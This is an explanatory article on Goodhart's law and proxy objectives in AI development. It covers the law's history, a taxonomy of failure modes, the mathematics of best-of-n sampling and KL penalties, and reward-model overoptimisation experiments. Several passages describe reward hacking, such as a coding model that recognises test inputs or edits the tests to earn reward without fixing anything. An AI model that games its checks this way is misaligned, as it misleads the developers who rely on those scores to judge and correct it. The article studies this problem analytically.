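# Goodhart's law and proxy objectives in feedback-driven AI development

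## What Goodhart's law says, and where proxies enter AI training

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistic tends to lose its value as a measure once people start using it to guide their decisions. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the remark about monetary policy in 1975. Writers on education, management and, more recently, artificial intelligence have since adopted it. Developers train and select AI systems using scores because the qualities they want, such as helpfulness or correct code, are slow and expensive to check. The law concerns what can go wrong when a score stands in for such a quality and training or selection pushes the score up strongly.

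### From monetary targets to a general adage

In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so they began to target an intermediate quantity, the money stock. Goodhart describes the episode in a first-person account that a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart’s law* (2018). Each country tended to choose the measure of money whose past relationship with nominal incomes, and so with inflation, looked most stable. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property boom and bust could explain some of that, but the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures the authorities had targeted. In Britain the trouble followed a change of system in 1971. Goodhart called the experience "troublesome and at times unhappy" in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), a reprint of his 1975 paper.

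At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart turned this into a law that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". He later called it a "humorous, throwaway line" based on only limited observation. In an interview for the book *Tickbox*, quoted in Radix UK's *Big data*, he complained mildly that he is better known for it than for his academic articles. He contrasts it with the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so data from the old policy mislead about the new one. He thinks his law contains the core of that argument without the underlying theory.

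Most people quote a later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote it in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article on the auditing of British universities. FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, notes that she was writing about examination performance.

Some scholars credit the American psychologist Donald Campbell with identifying the problem before Goodhart. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the processes it is meant to monitor. *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), which states the law, came out after Goodhart's talk, but Campbell had presented a version in Hungary in May 1974, and formulations of the idea go back to 1969. Manheim (2020), in *Building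 Less Flawed Metrics*, concludes that Campbell noted the problem first and Goodhart noted it independently, and the dates appear to support Campbell's priority.

### Three claims under one name

Goodhart's and Strathern's sentences both describe people losing the ability to learn from a number what they used to learn from it. Neither covers what then happens to the underlying goal, such as controlling inflation or teaching students. Campbell's sentence adds that the process itself is damaged. Discussions of AI call all of this "Goodhart's law", but it helps to separate three claims: the score may become less informative among the options that score highly, the outcome it is meant to track may stop improving while the score still rises, or that outcome may get worse.

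LessWrong, an online forum on rationality and AI, illustrates the law with a Soviet story about a factory that planners graded on the number of shoes it made, so it made many tiny ones. If the factory pads its count a little, the count becomes a less accurate measure of the supply of wearable shoes, but that supply still grows. If every extra shoe is tiny, the supply of wearable shoes doesn't change. If the tiny shoes use up the leather, people have fewer wearable shoes than before the grading began.

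*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) defines these outcomes formally. The proxy is M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy between proxy and goal. The paper represents optimisation by keeping only the cases in which M exceeds a threshold m, and then raising m as far as possible.

| Outcome | Correlation of goal and proxy where M > m | Average goal where M > m |
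|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | stays positive | rises to its maximum |
| Benign | falls to zero | rises to its maximum |
| Weak | no condition | stays below some level short of the maximum |
| Strong | no condition | falls to its minimum |

The benign row applies, for instance, when the goal and the discrepancy both follow bell curves and the goal varies more. The proxy then becomes nearly useless for ranking the very best cases, but choosing by it still improves the goal, so Strathern's sentence can be true without any harm to the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi obtain the strong outcome in a different example, where the discrepancy has a heavy tail and its largest values occur with small values of the goal.

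The definitions are rather coarse for a developer. A goal that rises, peaks and falls halfway back counts as weak, as does one that levels off and stays level, because the definition requires only that the average stay below the maximum. AI researchers use a separate term, overoptimisation, for when the proxy score is still rising but the outputs serve the goal less well.

### One request and five proxies

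Suppose a programmer asks an AI model to fix a program that sometimes crashes. The goal, or true objective, of the model's developers is an answer that makes the program work on every input it will receive, breaks nothing else, and leaves code that the next reader can understand. An expert might need a day to check all that, and training requires judging a very large number of answers. Developers therefore use several proxies, which are measurable scores that stand in for the goal.

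Human preference is usually the first proxy. Developers show paid raters two candidate code fixes and ask which is better. A rater with ten minutes may judge the fixes by their explanations without running the code. OpenAI acknowledges in a post on the mathematics of Goodhart's law that even human preferences "can fail to measure what we really care about".

Raters are too slow to judge every answer produced during training, so developers train a second model, called the reward model, to predict their choices. It gives each answer to a request a score, with higher scores for answers that raters would probably prefer. It reproduces the raters' mistakes and adds errors of its own, especially on answers unlike those in its training data.

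The number then serves as the reward in reinforcement learning (RL), which makes behaviour more likely the more reward it earns. The model writes a fix, the fix gets a score, and the training algorithm makes the model more likely to write fixes like the high-scoring ones. When the reward comes from people's judgements in this way, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

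Code can be checked in an easier and seemingly more objective way. A grader, which is an automatic check that assigns the reward, runs the repaired program against a set of software tests and gives the reward if they all pass. (For an essay, the grader may be another language model.) However, the tests cover only the cases their author thought of. A fix that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs gets full reward without repairing anything. This is a simple instance of reward hacking, which means getting a high score by a route the designers did not intend and would reject.

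After training, developers test the model on a benchmark, a fixed set of repair tasks, and compare the percentage it solves with the previous version's. The benchmark is a proxy for all the repair requests customers will make, including requests in programming languages the benchmark may not include.

After release, the programmer who asked for the fix can rate it with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users who rate a fix tend to do so before the crash has had much chance to recur, and many users never rate one.

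In ordinary use, all five scores tend to rise when the fixes get better. Developers rely on the scores because of this pattern, which is the sort of observed regularity Goodhart had in mind.

### How hard a process pushes the score

Optimisation pressure is how strongly selection or training has pushed a system towards a higher score. The simplest way to apply it is best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n fixes, the reward model scores each one, and the user receives the one with the highest score. This does not change the model, but it can compete with reinforcement learning. In WebGPT, a system that browses the web to answer questions, OpenAI found that taking the best of 64 answers outperformed its RL-trained model, perhaps partly because 64 attempts visit many more websites.

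To compare the two methods on a common scale, researchers use KL divergence. Let P be the probability distribution of the model's outputs before optimisation and Q the distribution afterwards. The KL divergence is the average, over outputs x drawn from Q, of the natural logarithm of Q(x)/P(x), the factor by which x has become more likely. It is measured in nats and is zero when the distribution has not changed.

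A special case makes the quantity easier to picture. Suppose the procedure is to keep drawing outputs until one lands in some accepted set. The KL divergence is then minus the logarithm of the set's original probability, so accepting only the top 1 per cent of outputs costs ln 100, about 4.6 nats. Best-of-n sampling roughly amounts to accepting the top 1/n. Its exact value, provided no two outputs tie, is

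KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

which gives 0.6 nats for n = 4 and 3.2 nats for n = 64. Reaching 10 nats takes an n of around 60,000, by OpenAI's reckoning, and this is why developers who want more pressure turn to reinforcement learning. The unit measures only how far the outputs have moved. Two methods can travel the same distance and leave the goal in different places, or, in OpenAI's phrase, "not all nats are equal".

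### Two loops, both of which optimise

The training loop is the cycle of writing a fix, scoring it and adjusting the model. It repeats automatically, with no human decision in each round. The development loop is a slower cycle around it, in which developers test models and then change the objective, the data or the training method, increasingly with help from AI systems. The reward model and the software tests affect the model mainly through the training loop, while the benchmark and the user ratings affect it mainly through the development loop. Developers may also use the ratings as training data, in which case the ratings affect the model through both loops.

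Development also optimises, though less obviously than training, because each step looks like an ordinary sensible decision. Suppose a team trains twenty variants of its coding model, runs them all on the benchmark and ships the highest scorer. This is best-of-n sampling with whole models in place of answers, and with n = 20 the formula above gives about 2 nats. That figure probably understates the pressure, because the team will then read through the failures, pick new data that it expects to raise the score, and start again from the winner next month. This is a far more directed search than drawing at random, and it can happen without any benchmark question entering a model's training data.

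In *Goodhart's law*, Goodhart similarly observes that authorities such as central bankers often feel an incentive to show that they have met a target, and may change their own behaviour or tolerate some manipulation by those they regulate. A company that has promised a better benchmark result is in much the same position.

The training algorithm cannot find out that the tests are poor, whereas a developer who reads a fix and sees that it merely recognises the test inputs can write better tests. But if the developer keeps whichever change makes the visible failures go away, that change may only have made the failures harder to see.

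### Four ways for a proxy to come apart from its goal

Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, which *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) later defined more precisely. The paper describes a regulator, anyone who uses a metric to steer a system. The regulator wants the system to be in a state s with a high value of the goal G(s), but can act only on the metric M(s). In the simplest case, the regulator accepts only states in which M(s) reaches some threshold.

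Regressional Goodhart occurs when the proxy equals the goal plus a random error, because choosing high proxy values also chooses high errors. If a university admits the hundred applicants with the best marks in a single exam, it gets able students who, on average, were also lucky that day and are somewhat weaker than their marks suggest. Similarly, the winning fix in best-of-64 sampling is better than average, but the reward model has probably overrated it. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact metric.

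Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection moves the system outside the range in which anyone had checked the proxy. Their everyday example is a wind gauge that reads too low above its design limit, so the usual relation between measured wind speed and storm damage fails there. They distinguish two causes. The assumed relation may have been a simplification that was close enough in the ordinary range, as a straight line can approximate a short stretch of curve. Or the world may work differently past some boundary. In an AI case, suppose raters preferred fixes with a paragraph of explanation to fixes with none, in data where no explanation ran past a page. A reward model that has learned "longer is better" will predict those choices well. Training against it can push the coding model towards ten pages of explanation, but the raters' choices provide no evidence about explanations that long.

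Both of these effects can arise when the regulator only selects. Causal Goodhart arises when the regulator intervenes and the intervention breaks the link that made the proxy informative. A teacher who alters the grades in the register raises the metric without adding to anyone's learning. Less blatantly, a teacher might drill general test-taking skills, after which a pupil's score on one test is likely to be a worse predictor of their score on another. In AI development, developers might notice that well-commented code tends to be correct, because careful programmers write both, and start to reward comments. The model then writes more comments, but its code is no more correct than before. The correlation would have been useful enough if the developers had only selected the best-commented fixes from existing human work.

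Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with goals of its own. In a teaching experiment in Texarkana, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught the answers to specific items on the final test. In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) analyzed a version for prediction models like those lenders use to score consumer credit. A statistician fits the model to honest historical data and makes it public. Future applicants then alter their inputs, weighing a better prediction against the cost of the alteration. Other things equal, they make the largest changes to the inputs the model weights most heavily. If the cost grows with the square of the alteration and is the same for every input, an uncorrected model overpredicts by an amount proportional to the sum of its squared weights. A statistician who knows the costs can correct for this in advance,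 but applicants still manipulate their inputs, at a cost to themselves and to no effect.

Goodhart's own case belongs with these last examples because people were responding to a policy. Regressional and extremal effects can appear in AI training without anyone responding to anything, so the term "Goodhart's law" now covers much more than it did originally.

The kinds also overlap. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a "cobra effect", in which a regulator gives an agent an incentive to raise a metric and the agent raises it through a cause the regulator had not accounted for. The name comes from a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. A coding model that learns under reinforcement learning to edit the tests fits both this description and their account of causal Goodhart by manipulation of the metric. Whether the model counts as an adversary depends on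 how far one credits it with goals of its own, but the edit raises the reward in either case.

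## Why choosing by an imperfect score falls short of the goal

The regressional case in Manheim and Garrabrant's classification is simple enough to work out exactly. If the errors follow a bell curve, the goal keeps improving as selection gets stricter, but it lags further behind the proxy. With other kinds of error, the goal can level off or fall, and a developer cannot tell which case applies from the overall correlation between proxy and goal.

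### When the errors follow a bell curve

Let G be the goal value of an output and M = G + ξ its proxy score, where ξ is the error. Suppose that G and ξ are normally distributed with mean zero and independent of each other, so an output's goal value doesn't help predict the error in its score.

How good is an output with score m, on average? Try a prediction of the form kM, and choose k so that the leftover part, G − kM, has zero covariance with M. Under independence the covariance of G and M is just Var(G), and the variance of M is Var(G) + Var(ξ), so k has to be the first divided by the second. For normal variables, zero covariance also implies independence. The leftover part therefore averages zero at every score, which gives

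E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ)).

The fraction is below 1 whenever the score contains any error. If both variances are 1, the fraction is one half, so an output that scores 4 has a true value of 2 on average.

Best-of-n sampling keeps the highest-scoring of n samples. The largest of n standard normal draws averages 1.54 for n = 10, 2.51 for n = 100 and 3.85 for n = 10,000. The score has standard deviation √2, so the winner's average score is √2 times these values, and its average goal value is half its average score.

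| n | Proxy score of the winner | Goal value of the winner | Goal value if the developer could choose by the goal itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

Anyone who took the scores at face value would overrate the winner by 1.09 at n = 10 and by 2.72 at n = 10,000. But at every n, choosing by the proxy still achieves about 71 per cent of what perfect measurement would, a share equal to the correlation between proxy and goal here.

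As in every benign case, the proxy becomes less useful for ranking the candidates that survive selection, but *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) showed that this happens extremely slowly. The paper estimates that the goal and proxy stay usefully correlated among the top fraction α of scores while α is above roughly exp(−1/(2ε²)), where ε² is the error's variance divided by the goal's. If the error has 1 per cent of the goal's variance, that limit is about 2 in 10²², which is far stricter than any selection a developer could carry out.

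Normal errors do not have to be independent of the goal for selection to raise it. Majka and El-Mhamdi model the goal and the error as jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. Among outputs whose proxy score exceeds a high threshold m, the average goal is then about m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c). The numerator is the covariance between goal and proxy, so in this model, if the two are positively correlated on ordinary outputs, the average goal rises under any amount of selection.

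### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts call the gap between the winner's score and its real value the optimizer's curse. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) explained that an analyst who picks the alternative with the highest estimated value should expect it to fall short of that estimate, even if every estimate is right on average. In their simplest illustration, reproduced in the wiki entry *Optimizer's curse*, three alternatives are all worth zero and each estimate has a random error with standard deviation 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is 0.85. This disappointment shrinks when the true values are further apart, which remained true after Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of the paper's figures.

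In their Bayesian remedy, the analyst starts with a prior belief about how much true values vary and shrinks each estimate towards the prior mean, with noisier estimates shrinking more. The formula above is the simplest version. If all the estimates are equally noisy, they all shrink by the same factor, so the same option wins and only the forecast of its value improves.

When some estimates are noisier than others, shrinking them toward a prior can change which action is chosen. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "Goodhart's Curse" for the combination of the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law, and Arbital's encyclopedia article *Goodhart's Curse* gives an example with ten actions. Five are worth 10 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 2. The other five are worth −20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 100. Choosing the highest estimate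 picks one of the bad five about nine times in ten, typically one with an estimate near 90. Suppose an analyst has a prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 20. The analyst would shrink an estimate of 93 for a bad action to about 4, leave the best good action's estimate of about 12 almost unchanged, and so choose the good action.

Yudkowsky doubts that this correction solves the problem for a powerful AI system. It relies on the prior and the stated error sizes, and a search over a very large space of options will tend to find options for which those are badly wrong. The AI's objective may also be defined wrongly. In that case, more evidence makes the system better at predicting what will score highly but doesn't bring the objective any closer to what the developers intended.

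The argument shows that a wider search finds larger errors, but not that results on the goal get worse. In the normal model, the winner's error also grows without limit, yet results on the goal improve. Arbital acknowledges this, credits the observation to Scott Garrabrant, and concedes that nobody had yet written out convincing conditions for Goodhart's Curse.

### An example in which the goal falls

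In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) gives an example small enough to calculate by hand. A model answers a request with one of three outputs. The goal is acceptability, the probability that an output is acceptable. The proxy gives 60 per cent weight to acceptability and 40 per cent to a spurious feature that the preference data happened to reward.

| Output | Probability | Acceptability | Spurious feature | Proxy |
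|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

In the coding case, C might be a poor fix with an unusually persuasive explanation.

Under best-of-n sampling, C wins if it appears at least once among the n draws, which has probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ. B wins only if all n draws are B, which has probability 0.49ⁿ. Otherwise A wins.

| n | A wins | B wins | C wins | Average acceptability | Average proxy |
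|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 86% | 6% | 8% | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 82% | under 1% | 18% | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 13% | under 1% | 87% | 0.47 | 0.64 |

A little selection helps because it mostly replaces B with A. By n = 4 hardly any B is left, and further draws mainly increase the chance of finding a C. The proxy score rises throughout, but acceptability peaks at n = 4 and from n = 19 is lower than with no selection.

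Gans's own version uses reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which subtracts λ from the expected proxy score for each nat of divergence between the trained model's output distribution and the original. The best policy under this penalty multiplies each output's original probability by exp(proxy/λ), then rescales the results to sum to 1. With the numbers above, acceptability rises to about 0.86 as λ falls to 0.035, drops below its starting value when λ is under about 0.008, and approaches 0.4 as λ goes to zero.

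Before any selection, the correlation between proxy and goal is about 0.88, higher than the 0.71 in the normal example, where 10,000 draws did no harm. The correlation doesn't reveal the problem because it is an average over ordinary outputs, only 2 per cent of which are C, and the proxy ranks A and B perfectly. A developer who reads 50 sampled outputs has a 36 per cent chance of not seeing C at all. With best-of-100 sampling, however, users receive C most of the time, even though it had little effect on the correlation. Checking whether the highest-scoring outputs were acceptable would have exposed the problem, because C scores highest.

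The example also fits a hint on Arbital about the missing conditions. Making people truly happy would produce more smiles than usual, but maximising smiles might produce molecular smiley faces and no happiness. Similarly, A is the best output and scores well on the proxy, but another output scores higher.

### Why the tails of the error matter

In the three-output example, the proxy's error on C is unusually large, and C is also the worst output. To study the size of errors separately, we can return to a proxy whose error is independent of the goal. An output with an extremely high score might be very good, have a very large error, or be somewhat better than usual with a somewhat larger error than usual. Which explanation is most likely depends on how quickly extreme values of quality and error become rare.

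For a standard normal variable, exceeding 11 is about 40,000 times rarer than exceeding 10. Each extra unit reduces the probability by a larger factor than the last, so two such variables are most likely to reach a large total by each contributing half. For a variable whose chance of exceeding x is proportional to 1/x³, exceeding 11 is only 1.33 times rarer than exceeding 10. If the error behaves like this and the goal is normal, a very high score almost certainly comes from a very large error on an output of ordinary quality. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t. Power laws are heavy-tailed, and the normal distribution is light-tailed.

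El-Mhamdi and Hoang worked through several combinations, all with independent errors.

| Goal | Error | As selection tightens |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | The average goal keeps rising |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | The average goal rises, then levels off |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law | The average goal rises, then falls back to its unselected value |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail than the goal's | The correlation among top scores approaches 1 |
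| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail than the goal's | The correlation among top scores turns negative |

The exponential case is borderline. However large the error already is, another unit is equally unlikely, so past a certain threshold the mix of good and bad outputs that pass stops changing. If the average error is 0.1, the average goal value among those outputs levels off at about 0.90.

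With power-law errors, the correlation turns negative because bad outputs that pass the threshold tend to score higher than good ones that pass. To pass a threshold m, an output of quality g needs an error of at least m − g, so a bad output needs a larger error. When a power-law error exceeds some level, it does so by an amount that is, on average, proportional to that level.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb from these cases that the selected fraction should be no smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between goal and proxy. For ρ = 0.9, the smallest fraction allowed is the top 49 per cent, and selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is much too strict as a general limit. In the normal example, selection broke it without harm at a correlation of 0.71, and in one of their own power-law examples the trouble begins only at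 around the top one in four million. The rule is better read as a warning about what can happen when nobody knows how the errors are distributed.

They also simulated a recommender system whose designers underestimate how much users' tastes drift towards what they see. Across candidate algorithms, the designers' measure and the true goal correlated at 0.8. Of 100,000 candidates, the one that did best on the designers' measure scored 986 on the true goal, although 56,539 was achievable. They call their simulation suggestive rather than compelling, which seems right for a model with one adjustable parameter.

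Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved more general results. If the error is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average goal value among outputs scoring above a threshold returns to its unselected level as the threshold rises. The proof needs a slightly stronger condition than heavy tails, but the usual heavy-tailed examples meet it. If instead the error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential and the goal has no upper limit, the average goal value rises without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang could only compute numerically the case of a uniform goal with log-normal errors, where the average goal value seemed to rise, fall and then rise again. Log-normal errors satisfy the first theorem, so the second rise, if real, must be temporary.

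The names for these outcomes are confusing. When the correlation turns negative and the goal falls back to its unselected average, El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the result "strong" Goodhart, but it is only "weak" by Majka and El-Mhamdi's definitions. Kwa and colleagues call it "catastrophic". A reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the forum post that preceded their paper, objected that an outcome no worse than not optimising is hardly catastrophic. The objection is fair for the theorems with independent errors, although a company might still object to paying for optimisation that brought no improvement.

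### What a KL penalty can and cannot guarantee

Developers who use RLHF often add a KL penalty to keep the trained model close to the original one, because the reward model is more reliable on outputs like the original's. Kwa and colleagues asked whether this penalty prevents the model from earning high reward without achieving the intended goal.

With a heavy-tailed reward, a policy can raise its average reward substantially while staying very close to the original model. Suppose the chance that an output of the original model has a reward above x is 1/x³. A new policy produces outputs with a reward above 10,000 one time in a thousand and otherwise behaves as before. This raises the average reward by at least about 10, a thousandth of 10,000. The original model had a one in a trillion chance of producing such outputs, so the KL divergence is about 0.001 × ln(10⁹), or 0.02 nats. Producing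 outputs with a reward above a million, one time in a hundred thousand, gives the same gain for about 0.0003 nats. The theorem extends this to every heavy-tailed reward with a finite mean. However high the target average reward and however small the KL divergence allowed, some policy meets both requirements. If the goal is light-tailed, such a policy barely improves it, because at least 99.9 per cent of its outputs are the same as before.

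If the reward is light-tailed, a small KL divergence can raise its average only by a limited amount. For a standard normal reward, a divergence of 0.02 nats can raise the average by at most 0.2. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the goal and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the goal has no upper limit, then the average goal under the best policy grows without limit as the developer relaxes the penalty.

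The negative result is about which policies exist, and training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that under an ordinary penalty, the reward and the KL divergence would both keep growing, and performance on the goal might then improve too. They are more worried about training with a fixed cap on the KL divergence. Once the average reward is large, a policy at the cap may gain more by making its rare exploits more extreme, even though this lowers quality everywhere else.

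A bounded reward rules out heavy tails, but it can introduce another error. If developers clip the profits that a stock-trading agent receives as reward, the agent has no incentive to seek gains or avoid losses beyond the clipping limits.

Kwa and colleagues tested which case applies in practice on two open reward models, one built on a language model with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. When Starling scored 16,000 texts written by a chat model, the rewards looked approximately normally distributed. Its rewards for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. The researchers then ran an adversarial search for high-scoring strings. Producing the best one 1 per cent of the time would require about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. This suggests light tails, but the search covered only a tiny part of the possible inputs,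 and the models were small even for 2024.

### When the error depends on the goal

All the reassuring results outside the normal model assume independence, and weaker conditions that sound sufficient are not. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, the goal follows a standard normal distribution. If the goal value lies between −1 and 1, the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2, and otherwise there is no error. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every goal value. But an output can pass a threshold of 10 in only two ways. It can have a true value above 10, which has a chance of about 8 in 10²⁴, or it can be a mediocre output with a large error, which has a chance of about one in two million. Hard selection therefore returns mediocre outputs. (The paper gives the limit of the average goal as 0. A direct calculation gives 1, because among mediocre outputs those near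 1 need the smallest errors, but the goal stops improving either way.)

The result is even worse in Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of the strong outcome, where the largest errors fall on the worst outputs. The goal follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and a parameter b controls how quickly the error's tail thins. With b = 4 and a minimum error of 1, the proxy and goal have a correlation of about 0.65. Selecting scores above 5, roughly the top 3 per cent, raises the average goal to about 3.5. Selecting scores above 20, about the top one in 8,000, lowers it to about 0.001, close to the minimum of 0. A lighter-tailed error makes the eventual collapse faster here because an extreme error is then a more reliable sign of a very low goal value. The advice to look for light-tailed errors is sound when errors are independent of the goal but can mislead when they depend on it.

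If the goal has no lower limit, choosing by an imperfect score can lead to arbitrarily bad outcomes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give an example in which the score's error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every goal value, but a slightly heavier tail at lower goal values. As selection tightens, the average goal value of the selected options falls towards minus infinity. A developer who checked the error's mean and variance at each goal value would not detect the problem.

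Dependence between error and true quality may well be the more important problem for language models. In experiments, quality has fallen when developers optimised hard against small reward models, and Kwa and colleagues point out that this should not happen if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. Since the rewards they measured looked light-tailed, they suspect that the outputs a reward model overrates most have features that people dislike. They also allow that a better search might reveal heavy tails in open reward models, or that the reward models in those experiments might have had heavier-tailed errors than the ones they tested.

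## How far a reward model can be optimised before quality falls

In the experiments that Kwa and colleagues tried to explain, quality improves at first as optimisation against a reward model gets stronger, then peaks and declines while the reward keeps rising. The peak depends on the errors of real reward models, so theory alone can't locate it. In measurements, larger reward models and more preference data raise the peak, though the benefit of extra data shrinks quickly.

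### Measuring quality under best-of-n sampling

To draw such a curve, a researcher needs to know how far optimisation has moved the outputs and how good they now are. With best-of-n sampling, the obvious way to estimate quality is to run the procedure many times and average the winners' goal values. This wastes most of the samples. OpenAI recommends a more economical estimator. Draw N outputs once, with N at least as large as n, and rank them by proxy score from 1 (worst) to N (best). Every group of n outputs among the N is a possible best-of-n trial. The output with rank i wins a group if the other n − 1 members all rank below it. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a, the estimate is

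average goal value at n = Σ G(xᵢ) × C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n).

With N = 4 and n = 2, there are six pairs. The top output ranks higher in three of them, the second in two, the third in one and the last in none, so their goal values get weights of 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 and 0. The same samples also give an estimate for every other n up to N.

The KL divergence needs no samples at all. Give each output its percentile u in the original model's proxy ranking, so that u is uniform between 0 and 1. The highest of n percentiles has density nuⁿ⁻¹, which is also the factor by which best-of-n makes an output at that percentile more likely. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the winners, which is ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u). Among winners ln u averages −1/n, and this gives the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n. Language models sometimes produce the same answer twice, and with ties the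 formula is only an upper bound, as Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) note in *Helping or Herding?*

In tasks such as summarisation, OpenAI could typically use reinforcement learning to move a model around 10 nats from its starting point before performance on the true goal began to decline. Best-of-n sampling needs some 60,000 draws per request to reach the same distance.

### The gold-model experiment

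Finding where quality peaks requires accurate averages at many levels of optimisation, and human judgements are too expensive for that. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced people with a "gold" reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for validation. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

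Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, whose average gold score is set to zero. Two formulas, each with fitted coefficients α and β, describe the gold scores well. The other rows of the table follow from the formulas by calculus.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score | d(α − βd) | d(α − β ln d) |
| Value of d at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
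| Gold score at the peak | α²/(4β) | β × e^(α/β − 1) |
| KL divergence at which the whole gain is lost | 4 times that at the peak | about 7.4 times that at the peak |

Gao and colleagues chose these formulas because they fitted the curves, and did not derive them from a theory. They settled on the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The RL formula probably fails close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

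Larger reward models were harder to overoptimise. In both formulas, β shrank smoothly as the reward model grew, and in the RL formula one value of α fit all sizes. If α stays the same, halving β doubles the best-of-n peak and moves it to four times the KL divergence.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Adding new comparisons helped more than repeating the same ones. Guessing gives a validation loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons reduced it to 0.686 and four passes to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655.

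A KL penalty did not postpone the decline. At a given KL divergence, models trained with a penalty had higher proxy scores than unpenalised models but no better gold scores. The penalty only made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. If it holds generally, developers need to know roughly where the gold score peaks before they can choose a good penalty.

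A developer cannot carry a safe KL limit over from one method to another. Reinforcement learning (RL) took far more KL divergence than best-of-n both to improve the gold score and to damage it. Each RL update starts from the result of the previous one, and the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of updates, whereas best-of-n searches close to the original model. The two methods looked much more alike in a plot of gold scores against proxy scores, although RL reached a higher peak.

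If the reward model's errors followed a bell curve and were independent of true quality, quality would keep rising with optimisation, so such errors cannot explain these falling curves. Gao and colleagues think extremal Goodhart is the main cause, because optimisation moves the answers outside the range of the training comparisons. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately from other explanations.

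They also expected a larger language model to exploit the proxy faster, but it did not. The model with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score and gained less than the one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. A comparison of only two sizes is weak evidence for a general rule. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) lists this result beside earlier work in which more capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward than weaker ones. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, likewise argue that reward hacking gets worse as models become more capable.

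### How much the amount of preference data limits the gain

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. If a developer has M comparisons and allows a KL divergence of at most K nats, the largest attainable gain in gold reward grows roughly in proportion to

√(min(log M, K)).

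Either the data or the KL budget is the bottleneck, and increasing the other one doesn't help.

The theory treats optimisation as a selection problem. There is a large stock of possible responses whose gold rewards are independent normal draws with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of them suitable. The developer sees the results of M comparisons, made without advance knowledge of the rewards or the prompt, and must then pick a suitable response. The original model picks without any information about rewards and so averages μ. Aouad and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this average by more than

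σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

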